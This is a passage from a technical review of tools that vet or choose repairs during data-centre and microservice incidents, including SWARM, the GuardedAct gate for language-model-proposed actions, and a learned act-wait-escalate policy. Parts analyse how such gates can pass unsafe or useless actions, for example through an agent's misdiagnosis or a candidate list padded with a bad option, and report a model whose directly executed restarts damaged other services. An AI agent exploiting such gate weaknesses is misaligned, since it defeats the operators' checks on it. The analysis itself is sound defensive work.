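FCT₉₉ is the 99th-percentile completion time, T₁ is the 1st-percentile throughput and T_avg is the average throughput. With all weights at 1, a healthy network scores 3. Setting the weights is difficult in the same way as setting λ in the survey's formula, because somebody has to decide how much slower small requests may get in exchange for faster bulk transfers. But all three terms are ratios to normal operation, so they are easier to compare than blast radius and minutes of outage.

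### Distance from the best action

SWARM's developers emulated a small network in software, where they could run the alternative actions and see which was best, so they did not have to rely on replaying old incidents. They scored each method by its *performance penalty*, the percentage by which its chosen action is worse than the best one. If the best action gives a completion time of 10 milliseconds and the chosen one gives 12, the penalty is 20%.

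The experiments covered 57 cases, built from failures the provider commonly sees, and took about 4,000 hours of emulation. Traffic rates came partly from the provider's logs and flow sizes from an older study of data-centre traffic. The table shows the worst penalty on the 99th-percentile completion time when the operator's rule puts that measure first.

| Scenario | Cases | SWARM | Closest rival |
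|---|---|---|---|
| One or two links corrupt packets, other paths exist | 36 | 0.1% | 79.3% (CorrOpt) |
| A link loses half its capacity and becomes congested | 7 | 0.1% | 37.8% (NetPilot) |
| A rack's top switch corrupts packets, so its servers have no other path | 14 | 28.9% | 57% (playbook) |

SWARM's choices were at most 9% worse than the best action in the most common scenarios and at most 29% worse in the more complicated ones. The comparison uses the best version of each older method, chosen after the researchers tried several thresholds. They also excluded cases in which an older method cut the network in two, which the original NetPilot did in 16 of 32 pairs of link failures. Operators would therefore see worse results from the older methods than this comparison shows.

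Namyar and colleagues also claim that SWARM outperforms earlier systems by over 700 times in some cases. That figure is the ratio of 79.3% to 0.1% in the first row. Because the smaller number is so close to zero, a slight change in it would change the ratio a lot. A worst penalty of 0.2% would have cut the ratio to about 400. The difference of 79 percentage points is more informative. With CorrOpt's worst choice, the slowest short transfers took almost 80% longer than they had to.

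SWARM's advantage also depends on which measure the rule puts first. When that was average throughput, NetPilot and CorrOpt with suitable thresholds did about as well as SWARM on that measure in the first scenario. In the second scenario, one version of NetPilot had a throughput penalty 7.2% lower than SWARM's, but its completion times were 80% worse than the best action's. Only SWARM stayed close to the best on all three measures.

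In the first scenario, SWARM recommended doing nothing in more than 35% of the failure patterns. Under the rule that puts completion time first, it recommended leaving the second faulty link alone and bringing back the first in two patterns. This result is useful for checking agents, because an agent given an alarm and a list of commands may run one of them rather than do nothing.

A smaller test on real equipment gave similar results. The researchers made one link in a network of 12 switches lose 1 in 16 packets and another lose 1 in 256. SWARM picked the best action under the first rule and one within 1% of the best under the second. The worst available action would have made the slowest short transfers take more than ten times as long.

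The evidence on the quality of SWARM's choices comes from small networks, though. The emulated traffic, 12,000 new flows per second at 1,500 per server, corresponds to eight servers, and the researchers had to divide both traffic and link speeds by 120 to fit it on one machine. The physical network had six racks with five or six servers each. For large networks, they measured running time and the error from their shortcuts, but not whether the chosen action was the best. The test traffic also seems to have been generated from the same statistics as SWARM's samples, so these results apply to an operator who knows the traffic well.

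### Wrong inputs

The researchers separately tested how errors in the inputs affect SWARM's choices. In one test, they varied the loss rate on a link between a rack switch and the layer above. Leaving the link alone was better when the loss rate was below about 0.1%, and disabling it was better above that. The two actions gave similar results near the threshold, so choosing the wrong one there did little harm. The loss rate would have to be wrong by about a factor of ten for SWARM to choose a significantly worse action.

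The provider's alarm opens an incident when about one packet in a million is lost, but in this test network, disabling the link became the better choice only at about one in a thousand. Between those rates, an engineer would get an incident but should leave the link on. The threshold for disabling the link would be different in another network or under a different load.

The effect of traffic volume was less regular. Disabling a link with low loss did more harm as the arrival rate rose from 120 to 160 flows per second. Above 160, disabling the link completely congested the network, and the gap between disabling it and leaving it on narrowed, though leaving it on was still clearly better. At low rates, SWARM's choice between the two hardly mattered. The developers conclude that small errors in the arrival rate do little damage.

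The evaluation also covered two sending protocols, Cubic, which slows down sharply when packets are lost, and BBR, which does not. SWARM ranked the mitigations correctly under both, but its throughput estimates were more accurate when it used measurements from the protocol in use. The experiment was limited to one pair of faulty links and four mitigations.

All of these tests vary a numerical value, and none of them gives SWARM the wrong link or the wrong type of fault. SWARM relies on both being correct, so it runs only after engineers or another program have located the fault. The researchers suggest that SWARM could start earlier if it used a list of probable locations instead of a single confirmed one.

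This dependence is a security concern for the wrapper when an AI agent proposes the mitigation. Suppose the agent blames link A for packet loss on link B. If the wrapper passes that diagnosis to SWARM, SWARM will simulate a network in which A is faulty and may well rank the agent's proposal first. The wrapper can avoid this by taking the fault's location and loss rate from monitoring data, as long as that data is correct.

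### Effects outside the model

SWARM ranks only the mitigations it is given, so if the best one is missing, it will rank an inferior one first. The list can be broad, because SWARM accepts any action that an operator can express as a change to the network or its traffic, including moving a virtual machine. In the tests, it considered twice as many mitigations as the next-best system. The 2023 criticism that analytical tools cover few mitigations therefore applies less to SWARM than to its predecessors. However, someone still has to correctly express an improvised action as a change to the network or traffic.

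Traffic can also react to the mitigation. A service that stops getting answers may resend its requests, which adds load that the samples do not contain. SWARM's developers try to cover this by drawing many samples of demand from past statistics. Suitable statistics may not exist after a new kind of failure or when a data centre has just grown, so SWARM then uses a distribution that assumes as little as possible. If the results after a mitigation differ from the prediction, the developers recommend updating the inputs and running SWARM again. That works for a disabled link, which engineers can switch back on, but the first attempt has still affected customers.

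SWARM predicts how the network will behave once it has settled after a mitigation. It ignores the packets a switch drops while rebooting, for instance, so it would rate a reboot too favourably. It also does not cover networks that pause senders to avoid losing packets, which are increasingly common inside data centres. It leaves out failures in software such as load balancers, and it leaves out traffic between data centres on the grounds that this is a small share of the total.

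SWARM's measures cover only the network. Throughput and completion time are much closer to what customers notice than the utilisation of the busiest link, but they do not distinguish payment traffic from backup traffic. Predicting the effect on an application requires a model of the services that exchange the data. GuardedAct takes this approach by simulating microservices.

SWARM also does not estimate the chance that a mitigation triggers a new fault, so in the survey's formula it supplies the impact term and leaves the risk term at zero. In the Tokyo outage, it would have modelled the remaining devices as healthy and could have ranked removing the failing device as the best option each time.

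### Five minutes per decision

For a data centre with 16,000 servers, SWARM finds the best mitigation on the list in five minutes or less. To save time, it uses an approximate method of fair sharing, splits the traffic into smaller networks that it can simulate separately, and starts from a network that is already busy so that it needs fewer time steps. Together, these three shortcuts made the calculation about 106 times as fast, with an added error of at most 1.2%. SWARM also prepares the traffic samples in advance, because they do not depend on the fault.

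A five-minute wait matters little for a corrupted link that will wait days for a technician, but it is a long delay in a severe outage. In the worked decision from the first section, acting led to an average loss of 9.8 at the lower harm estimate, against 14 for waiting. Delaying the same action by five minutes raises its average loss to about 14.05, which removes the advantage of acting, so the check would be worth running only if it improved the choice. Running time grows almost in proportion to the number of servers, so a network a quarter of that size would need little more than a minute.

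The ranking also does not show whether the first-ranked action is good enough to run. Because doing nothing is one of the candidates, a wrapper could at least require an agent's proposal to beat it by more than the spread in the estimates. The wrapper could also tell the agent which candidates ranked clearly higher than its proposal, which is the kind of feedback Hamadanian and colleagues wanted their planner to receive. It would need other checks for harms that SWARM does not model.

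There is little evidence that anyone uses SWARM in production. Microsoft owns the patent *Impact-aware mitigation for computer networks* (Arzani, Namyar and colleagues, 2024), but companies patent many things they never use. Namyar, who is now at Microsoft Research, lists two of his other projects as deployed: Soroush, a method for max-min fair allocation that Microsoft uses to manage its network traffic, and a clock-synchronisation system at Google. SWARM is not on that list, which may be incomplete.

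## GuardedAct: rehearsing a repair in a simulated copy of the system

GuardedAct simulates the services that exchange traffic over a network, which SWARM leaves out. In the September 2026 preprint *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues treat every repair that a language model proposes as untrusted code. GuardedAct tries the repair on a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the live system, and then either runs it automatically or passes it to a person. This is similar to the wrapper that Hamadanian and colleagues proposed in 2023, but GuardedAct has been built and its results measured.

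### From a diagnosis to a risk score

GuardedAct gives a language model three inputs: a diagnosis from a separate program, a graph of which services depend on which, and recent measurements of each service's processor use, memory, latency (response time) and errors. The model returns a ranked list of candidate repairs. Each must be one of five *typed actions*: restart a service, drain it, shift its traffic, limit the rate of requests, or roll back its configuration. A typed action has fixed fields for the operation and the target, such as "restart" and "home-timeline service", whereas an unrestricted agent would write a shell command. The fixed fields let other programs determine what the action would change without interpreting a script.

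Many of the improvised mitigations that Chen and colleagues found at Microsoft would not fit any of GuardedAct's five action types. GuardedAct also has no action for adding capacity and none for doing nothing, the option SWARM often ranked first.

The twin consists of stubs, simple stand-ins for the services, connected in the same way as the real ones. Each stub replays the last five minutes of its service's measurements. The simulator applies a candidate to the target's stub, works out how the effects spread along the graph over 60 simulated seconds, and records the changes in latency, errors and throughput. From these it calculates the candidate's blast radius:

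B(*a*) = Σ w(*s*) · p(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the target in the graph. Cai and colleagues stop at three because effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study. The weight w(*s*) is the service's request rate, scaled between 0 and 1, and p(*s* | *a*) is the share of the 60 seconds during which the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its 99th-percentile latency is more than 50% above its level before the action, or if its error rate has risen by more than 5 percentage points.

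As an invented example, suppose a restart degrades a service with a weight of 0.8 for 15 seconds and another with a weight of 0.5 for 30 seconds. The blast radius is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The quantity p is a length of time in a simulation, although the preprint calls it a probability. If a restart has a one-in-four chance of corrupting a cache but the simulated restart leaves the cache intact, p is 0 and the score omits that risk.

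Weighting by traffic also makes low-traffic services count for little, however important they are. A payment service with a weight of 0.05 that fails for the whole minute adds 0.05 to B, slightly less than a recommendation service with a weight of 0.8 that slows down for four seconds. *Agar* (Deshpande, Yadwadkar and Arun, 2026), which presents a tool for predicting how changes affect microservices, describes a similar problem in a scaling program that pooled all requests. One type of request made up less than 0.6% of the traffic and had a typical 95th-percentile latency of about 1.1 seconds, far above the target of 0.3 seconds. The pooled figure stayed within the target, so the program took no action.

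The preprint also does not specify which way the arrows in the graph point, so it is unclear which services the sum includes. In *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (Krasnovsky and Zorkin, 2025), an arrow runs from a service to the one it calls. Under that convention, following the arrows from a restarted service would lead to the services it calls, and B would omit the services that call it, whose requests fail during the restart. To include those callers, an implementation also has to follow the calls backwards.

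### What the gate lets through

The second formula combines the blast radius with reversibility to give a *rollback confidence*:

RC(*a*) = 1 − (B(*a*) / B_max) · (1 − r(*a*))

B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidates in the current incident. The reversibility score r depends only on the type of action, and Cai and colleagues set it using 30 recovery records that they labelled by hand. GuardedAct runs an action automatically if RC is at least θ, a threshold that the operator chooses (0.6 by default), and otherwise escalates it. GuardedAct also labels each candidate as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the rule for running or escalating an action does not use this label.

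The preprint does not work out what the rule implies for each type of action, but this can be derived from the formula. B cannot exceed B_max, so RC cannot be lower than r. Rearranging the formula shows that an action passes exactly when B/B_max is at most (1 − θ)/(1 − r). With θ at 0.6, this gives the following limits.

| Action | r | Passes if B/B_max is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 1 (always passes) |
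| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Drain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.44 |

A configuration rollback passes regardless of what the simulation predicts. Even if every nearby service fails for the full minute in the twin, RC is still 0.90, so none of the thresholds tested, which went up to 0.9, would have stopped a rollback. The high reversibility score is reasonable because engineers can usually restore a configuration, but customers still suffer until someone does.

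The other four types have a different problem: the gate compares each candidate with the worst one on the list. Suppose the only candidates are the restart, with a blast radius of 0.45, and a drain, with 0.90. The ratio is 0.5, so the restart's RC is 0.55 and it goes to a person. If the language model then adds a badly chosen traffic shift with a blast radius of 1.5, the restart's ratio falls to 0.3 and its RC rises to 0.73. GuardedAct may now run the restart automatically, even though neither the restart nor the system has changed. This can happen without the model gaming the gate, because a longer list is more likely to contain a terrible candidate.

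Conversely, if the model proposes only one action, a restart, that restart is automatically the worst candidate, so RC is 0.10 and GuardedAct escalates it even if the blast radius is tiny. Both problems would go away if B_max were a fixed number, for instance one taken from the 50 past incidents that GuardedAct already uses for its labels.

### Five faults, 500 trials

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on the social network from DeathStarBench, a public collection of microservice applications for research. They ran it as 30 pods (a pod is the smallest unit that the cluster software Kubernetes starts and stops) and injected five faults:

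- a program that used 95% of the processor in the service for writing posts
- a five-second delay in the service for user timelines
- a memory leak in the service for home timelines
- an invalid rate limit at the web server in front
- an extra 200 milliseconds between the media service and its database

The GuardedAct experiments repeated each fault 100 times. Recovery meant that latency and errors returned to near normal within five minutes and stayed there for three checks in a row. Collateral damage was the share of previously unaffected services that were degraded after the repair.

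| | Direct execution | Fixed rules | Typed actions only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful undo after a failed health check | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions escalated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

In the direct version, a model of roughly GPT-4's ability wrote a repair and ran it at once. The memory leak had the worst results: aggressive restarts caused problems in three other services, and collateral damage reached 35%. Restricting the same model to the five typed actions cut the average damage by 11.4 percentage points, and the simulation and the gate together cut it by another 9.0. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the restriction, which needs no twin and adds no delay, so an operator who cannot build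 a simulator could still adopt it.

Some of the remaining 9.0 points may come from running fewer actions rather than from choosing them well. If the gate had escalated a random 35% of the typed actions and nobody had run those, damage would have fallen from 14.2% to about 9.2%. The measured 5.2% is clearly lower, so the gate does seem to pick out riskier actions, but on this assumption its selection accounts for about 4 of the 9.0 points.

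Cai and colleagues attribute the higher rate of successful undos to the sandbox, which they say checks in advance that an undo will work. But neither formula contains such a check. A simpler explanation is that the gate favours actions that are easy to undo anyway. STRATUS is built around a separate safeguard, which is undoing a failed repair in the live system.

### How escalated cases count as recoveries

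The preprint does not explain what happens to an action after GuardedAct escalates it, and the results depend heavily on this. If each trial had one action and an escalated action never ran, at most 65% of trials could have recovered. The reported figure is 87.4%, which means many trials recovered despite an escalation.

If a person approved the action, the reported recovery time leaves out the wait. GuardedAct's mean time to recovery is only 8.8 seconds longer than with typed actions alone, and the simulation accounts for 8.2 seconds of that. Waiting just one minute for approval in 35% of the trials would have added 21 seconds to the mean. The experiment may have assumed a reviewer who approves instantly, or GuardedAct may have moved on to a lower-ranked candidate. The mean may also exclude the escalated trials.

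These possibilities would affect an operator very differently. An on-call engineer who takes 12 minutes to arrive would miss the five-minute limit every time. Without a second candidate to run in the meantime, recovery could not exceed 65%, about the same as direct execution and well below the 78% for typed actions. GuardedAct might still be worth having for the damage it prevents, but it would no longer lead on both measures.

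In the threshold experiment, raising θ from 0.3 to 0.9 increases escalations from 5% to 80% and reduces recovery from 94% to 65%. It also reduces what the preprint calls the harm rate from 12% to below 2%. Cai and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, where the harm rate stays below 4% and 28% to 50% of actions go to a person. They do not define the harm rate. Collateral damage was 5.2% at a threshold within this range, so the two measures must differ.

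GuardedAct was also tested with one component removed at a time. Removing the sandbox reduced recovery most for the memory leak and the invalid rate limit, by 10 to 12 points. Removing the gate reduced recovery by 14 to 20 points, supposedly because risky actions went through and caused new failures. That drop would leave average recovery at about 67% to 73%, lower than the 78% for typed actions with neither sandbox nor gate.

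The result is also hard to reconcile with the threshold experiment. At θ = 0.3, GuardedAct escalates only 5% of actions and recovers 94% of trials. Removing the gate would let the remaining 5% through, which, with one action per trial, could lower recovery by at most 5 points. The reported drop is several times larger. The preprint doesn't report collateral damage for these reduced versions, even though the gate is meant to prevent it, and links to no trial records that could resolve the discrepancy. The ablations are therefore weak evidence about which component is responsible for GuardedAct's performance.

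### A harmless repair to the wrong service

In the experiments, the diagnosis was good enough to identify the faulty service. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that if the diagnosis identifies the wrong service, GuardedAct may automatically run an action that looks safe in the sandbox but does not fix the fault.

B measures harm to other services and r measures how easy the action is to undo, but neither measures whether the action helps. Suppose the home-timeline service is leaking memory, but the diagnosis wrongly identifies a small service that shortens web addresses as the cause. Restarting that service disturbs almost nobody, so the restart passes easily as long as another candidate is clearly worse. The leak continues, and if the system pages an engineer only when the gate escalates, the outage lasts longer than it would have without GuardedAct.

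A validator can also require evidence that an action will help. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of checking a proposed action in industrial plants. Symbolic checks apply fixed rules and need little computation, but they do not account for how the plant changes over time. A simulation can model those changes, and the validator accepts the action only if the simulated plant reaches a safe state in time and stays there.

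GuardedAct could add the same condition, but it would need a better simulated copy. A stub that replays rising memory use does not contain the leak itself, so a restart has nothing to repair. The result of the simulated restart therefore depends on what the simulator's designers assumed a restart does.

### Services missing from the graph

The blast radius calculation also assumes that the dependency graph is complete, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. A service missing from the graph adds nothing to B, and the 2023 proposal's causal graph has the same weakness. In the example above, the restart passed with a blast radius of 0.45 and an RC of 0.73. If the restart also disables a service with a weight of 0.9 for the full minute, but the graph lacks that connection, the true blast radius is 1.35 and RC should be 0.19.

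Gaps like this are common. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 673 of the 1,133 services on a large video platform had at least one point where work lost its link to the request that caused it. This can happen when a service puts a task in a custom queue and another process picks it up. The task still runs and the user notices nothing, but the trace shows it as the start of an unrelated request, so a graph built from traces lacks the connection. Dang and colleagues built an AI agent to repair these breaks, and over 112 days the share of broken calls fell from 20.1% to 8.6%. Other services produce no traces at all, which is why *TORAI* (2026), a method for finding the causes of faults, avoids the call graph.

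Another approach is to watch connections from inside the operating system. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a program that found all 20 services of a test system within three minutes. But the test load used all the connections about equally, so the developers have no evidence that the program finds connections that services rarely use. These include backup paths that carry traffic only during an outage, when a tool like GuardedAct would be running.

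### How well such simulations match live systems

Cai and colleagues do not report how often the twin's predictions matched what happened when the action ran. Krasnovsky and Zorkin ran the closest independent test, on the same social network. They built a dependency graph from traces, simulated millions of random failures on it, and then killed 30% of the real containers. The simulation predicted that 16.1% of requests would succeed, and 18.6% did. With three copies of five important services, the predicted and measured success rates were both 30.5%.

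That is encouraging, but their model treats each service as either working or stopped, so it can't predict slowdowns, which GuardedAct also has to do. The model was also less accurate when Krasnovsky (2025), in *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models*, repeated the test on a second application, a demonstration web shop. With 10% of the services down, the model predicted that 78.1% of requests would succeed, but only 68.3% did, so it missed almost a third of the failures. With 90% down, it underestimated the success rate by 12 percentage points. A restart usually stops one service, which is closer to the 10% case, where the model makes the system look safer than it is. The graph also varied from run to run, with between 22 and 30 connections found among the same 16 services.

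Predicting latency is harder because it rises abruptly when a machine nears its limit. In *Stress2Twin*, Jimenez Agudelo, Soto and colleagues (2026) measured three machines separately and combined the results into a model of a small cluster. They used the model to choose a configuration for each of 33 levels of load. When they accepted any configuration that the model predicted would stay within the limits, 21 of the 33 broke a limit in the real cluster. When they also required the model to predict that the configuration would stay within the limits at slightly higher loads, none of the chosen configurations broke a limit in the real cluster.

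Jimenez Agudelo and colleagues ran each version only once and chose the size of the safety margin on the same test, so the zero may be too optimistic. Even with the margin, a typical latency prediction was wrong by a factor of two. They recommend using the twin to rank configurations and mark out a safe region, not to predict latency. GuardedAct's threshold for degradation is a 50% rise, so an error of that size could hide a real degradation or produce a false one, although errors that affect the twin equally before and after the action would cancel out. Running each candidate a second time with somewhat more traffic would be a safeguard that takes little extra effort.

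Errors also add up along a chain of services. Deshpande and colleagues calculate that for 50 component models to all be right 95% of the time, each must be right about 99.9% of the time. Their tool therefore predicts a range for each service instead of a single value. GuardedAct could do the same and escalate whenever the range for B includes values that would fail the gate.

### Yesterday's measurements, and the last five minutes'

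Replayed measurements describe the system before the action, and some of the action's effects have no precedent in them. In the *Agar* study, one application ran well on Amazon's cloud but failed on a research cluster with much slower storage. New copies of three services started so slowly that Kubernetes timed them out before they could serve any requests. Automatic scaling kept adding copies, which did not help. A twin that assumed new copies would start as they had on Amazon's cloud would have approved each addition.

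Recent data helps only if it reflects the current fault. In *Darpan*, Wang and Buyya (2026) tested a twin for scheduling jobs across small devices and clouds. When they slowed the processors or the network without updating the twin, its predictions were off by 79.1% on average, compared with 20.3% when it was continuously recalibrated. GuardedAct's replay falls between these two cases, because if a fault began two minutes ago, three of the five minutes of data that the stubs replay predate it.

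Rehearsal can still help when the twin stays up to date with the live system. In another of Wang and Buyya's tests, a machine failed in the middle of a job. The job finished in 12.2 seconds on average when the replacement was chosen by simulation, compared with 18.3 seconds when it was fixed in advance.

The result of a rehearsal also goes out of date. In Wang and Buyya's tests, comparing 32 candidates instead of one increased the decision time from 0.02 to 0.6 seconds, and the share of decisions that were no longer feasible from 10% to 97%. They injected an average of five failures per second, far more than a real system would have, but GuardedAct's simulation is also much slower, at about eight seconds. If events that would change the verdict happened at random, once every five minutes on average, about 3% of verdicts would be stale after eight seconds, and 91% after the 12 minutes an engineer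 might take to arrive. *Darpan* checks a chosen action against the latest recorded state just before running it, and rejects an infeasible one within about two milliseconds. This checks only whether the action is still possible, so for an escalated action GuardedAct should rerun the whole simulation when the engineer opens the case.

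## Learning from past incidents whether to act, wait or call an engineer

GuardedAct needs a good simulated copy of the system to predict what a repair will do. Evidence from past incidents is easier to obtain, because the records already contain real actions and their outcomes. In a July 2026 preprint, Dai and colleagues used such records to train a program that decides whether to intervene in an incident. They argue that existing repair systems are built to generate actions, even though a wrong repair often does more harm than no repair.

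The program can take an action from a fixed catalogue, escalate to an engineer, wait for more data or do nothing. GuardedAct doesn't offer the options of waiting or doing nothing.

### A budget for failed repairs

Dai and colleagues describe the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions. At each step the system is in some state *s*, which here covers things like the symptoms, the suspected cause and how busy the engineers are. The program takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The constrained version adds a cost *c* and a limit *d*. In the form that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use for a related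 problem, the task is to find the policy that solves:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Dai and colleagues define the reward as a successful repair and the cost as a *false remediation*, an action that fails or does harm. The limit is the highest *false remediation rate* allowed.

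The survey's formula requires someone to choose λ, the weight given to each unit of risk. Here the operator instead sets a limit, such as one false remediation in ten, and training can find the weight. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, raise the penalty during training whenever the policy exceeds its limit. Most operators would probably find it easier to name a tolerable failure rate than to weigh outage minutes against blast radius.

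A budget on the average failure rate, though, lets the policy take more risky actions when more of the other incidents are easy. Suppose half of all incidents are clear, so that the best action fails 4% of the time, and half are murky, so that it fails 30% of the time. If the budget allows failed actions in 10% of all decisions, the policy can act on every clear incident and 53% of the murky ones. If the share of clear incidents rises to 80%, it can act on every murky one, although those actions still fail 30% of the time.

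The budget also counts clearing a cache to no effect and corrupting a database as one false remediation each. Even if the cost reflected severity, averaging could hide rare disasters. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost of 10 is well within a limit of 25, but the 10 bad runs each reach four times that limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore argues for checking each action as well as the total, and Dai and colleagues do this with a risk filter.

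### Two repairs that succeed equally often

To explain the filter, Dai and colleagues compare two repairs with the same chance of success.

| | Restart a database | Clear a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 70% | 70% |
| Blast radius | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Reversibility | 0.25 | 0.98 |

A program that ranks actions by success rate alone would rank clearing the cache and restarting the database equally, because each works 70% of the time. But they can differ in what happens the other 30% of the time. In the worked decision in the first section, a repair that works has a loss of 2 units, one that has no effect has a loss of 14, and one that does harm has a loss of 122. If clearing the cache never does harm, its expected loss is 5.6. If every failed restart does harm, restarting the database has an expected loss of 38, compared with 14 for waiting for an engineer. Real restarts would fall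 somewhere between these extremes, but their success rate would be 70% in every case.

The filter gives each action three risk scores between 0 and 1. It estimates *blast radius* by starting at the service that the action changes and spreading the effect along the dependency graph. This takes no simulation, but Dai and colleagues fit the spreading rule to a fixed graph, and they acknowledge it may need refitting where services are created and removed within minutes. *Irreversibility* is the probability that a rollback fails, so a reversibility of 0.25 becomes a risk of 0.75. *Uncertainty* is the disagreement among five models that each predict the action's outcome.

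The rule rejects any action that exceeds the threshold for blast radius, irreversibility or uncertainty, however good its other scores are. With illustrative thresholds of 0.5, restarting the database fails on both blast radius and irreversibility, while clearing the cache passes on both. The rule matters most for actions with one very bad score and otherwise good ones. Deleting the only copy of a small table might score 0.05 for blast radius, 0.95 for irreversibility and 0.05 for uncertainty. The average is 0.35, so a single average score with the same threshold would allow the deletion. The rule's weakness is that an action scoring 0.49 on all three passes, even though it is mediocre in every respect.

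The scores are also accurate only under the conditions they describe. Clearing a cache is usually safe, but until the cache fills up again, the requests it used to answer go to the database behind it. At peak time that can overload the database, and then a score of 0.10 is much too low.

### Eight similar incidents

To judge whether an action suits the current fault, the program retrieves the eight most similar incidents from the records and checks what worked in them. Dai and colleagues found that retrieving anywhere from 4 to 32 incidents makes little difference. With only two, an unusual incident has too much influence, and with 64, the program includes incidents that are not very similar.

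If an action worked in six of eight comparable incidents, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 41% to 93%. Eight incidents are therefore enough to rank candidate actions roughly, but not to distinguish an action that works 70% of the time from one that works 80% of the time.

In one case from the preprint, a *network partition*, in which parts of a system cannot reach each other, affected a payment service. Restarting a service that holds data in memory suited the fault best, with a score of 0.80, and a *runbook* (a fixed list of which action to take for which fault) also selected it. But the restart could have corrupted payments in progress and disturbed six other services. It scored 0.52 for blast radius, 0.59 for irreversibility and 0.38 for uncertainty. The filter rejected it because its irreversibility score exceeded the threshold of 0.55 for that state.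 The program instead drained the service's connections, which scored 0.21, 0.12 and 0.31 on the same measures, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

The filter's result was correct here, but the irreversibility score was only 0.04 above the threshold of 0.55. If that score came from counting failed rollbacks, an operator would need about 580 recorded attempts to be confident that the true figure was above 0.55. No team has that many for one kind of restart, so when a score is this close to the threshold, whether the filter gets the right result depends partly on chance.

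### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Train Ticket, a public test application with 41 services that imitates a railway booking site. They injected 11 types of fault and had a simulated operator respond, producing 8,320 records of decisions and outcomes.

| | Repair success | False remediation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 0.724 | 0.214 |
| Runbook | 0.761 | 0.183 |
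| Dai and colleagues' method | 0.786 | 0.112 |

The method escalated 36.5% of its decisions. Its false remediation rate was 39% lower than the runbook's, but some of that reduction may come from acting less often, as with GuardedAct. In a more informative comparison, Dai and colleagues adjusted their method and four other learned policies until each escalated about 34% of decisions. Their method then had a false remediation rate of 0.114, while the others had rates between 0.138 and 0.148. The 17% reduction against the best of these reflects better selection of actions, because every policy escalated about the same share. The comparison does not include the runbook or the language model.

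Removing one component at a time gave these results:

| Version | False remediation rate |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.112 |
| No penalty for actions that are rare in the records | 0.141 |
| One combined risk score | about 0.152 |
| No similar incidents | 0.158 |
| No risk filter | about 0.200 |

The filter contributes most, and without it the learned policy has a higher false remediation rate than the runbook. Keeping the three risks separate also accounts for a good part of the benefit. The filter's importance is encouraging for operators with few incident records, because thresholds on blast radius and reversibility do not require a learned policy. These operators could already apply such a filter to a language model's proposals.

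Dai and colleagues also gave the program some wrong diagnoses by replacing the true cause with a random one. With 10% of the diagnoses wrong, the program's false remediation rate rose to 0.128, while the runbook's rose to 0.206. With 30% wrong, the program's rate was 0.151. Random errors are probably easier to handle than real misdiagnoses, because a random cause often clashes with the symptoms. Real misdiagnoses tend to be plausible. They name a service that is slow because it depends on the faulty one, and the records may well contain similar incidents in which restarting that slow service helped.

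### When the engineers are busy

The gate compares the value of executing the best remaining action with the value of escalating to the on-call engineer. Escalation loses value as the engineer's workload rises, and the comparison also depends on how critical the service is to the business. At a load of 0.5, this adaptive gate escalated 27.8% of decisions, while a gate with a fixed threshold escalated 37.1%. At a load of 0.8, the rates were 2.8% and 7.2%. The fixed gate's rate also fell by about four fifths between those loads, although Dai and colleagues write that it barely scales down. Adaptation therefore accounts for only part of the adaptive gate's drop.

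There is a good theoretical case for adapting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can pass questions to experts with a queue. They proved that the best policy passes on a question if the model's chance of being right is below

τ(b) = 1 − M(b) / c

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer and M(b) is the full cost of adding one more question to a queue of length *b*, including the delay to later questions. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100. If the queue is empty and M is 10, the threshold is 90%, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right goes to an expert. If a long queue raises M to 40, the threshold drops to 60% and the system gives the same answer without asking anyone.

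In this model, *c* stays the same however long the queue is. This assumption suits customer questions better than outages, because engineers are often busiest when much of the system has failed and the rest has little spare capacity. If the cost of a mistake also rises fourfold, to 400, the threshold stays at 90% and the system should escalate as readily as before. A gate that responds only to workload would instead run almost everything itself during the worst outages. Accounting for the service's criticality does not fix this, because a service is just as critical on a quiet day.

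Tired people also make more mistakes, which is another reason to escalate less under load. Zhang and colleagues simulated an expert whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls as the number of cases grows. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Dai and colleagues instead assume that escalated cases are handled reliably, which favours any method that escalates a third of its decisions.

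### Is 0.112 more than 0.10?

For the main experiment, Dai and colleagues set a budget of 0.10 for the false remediation rate and measured a rate of 0.112. This small excess could be chance, because the budget applies to the expected rate, an average over all the incidents the policy could meet, while 0.112 comes from a finite set of test incidents. If they had set aside a fifth of the records for testing, a policy with a true rate of exactly 0.10 would show 0.112 or more about one time in 20.

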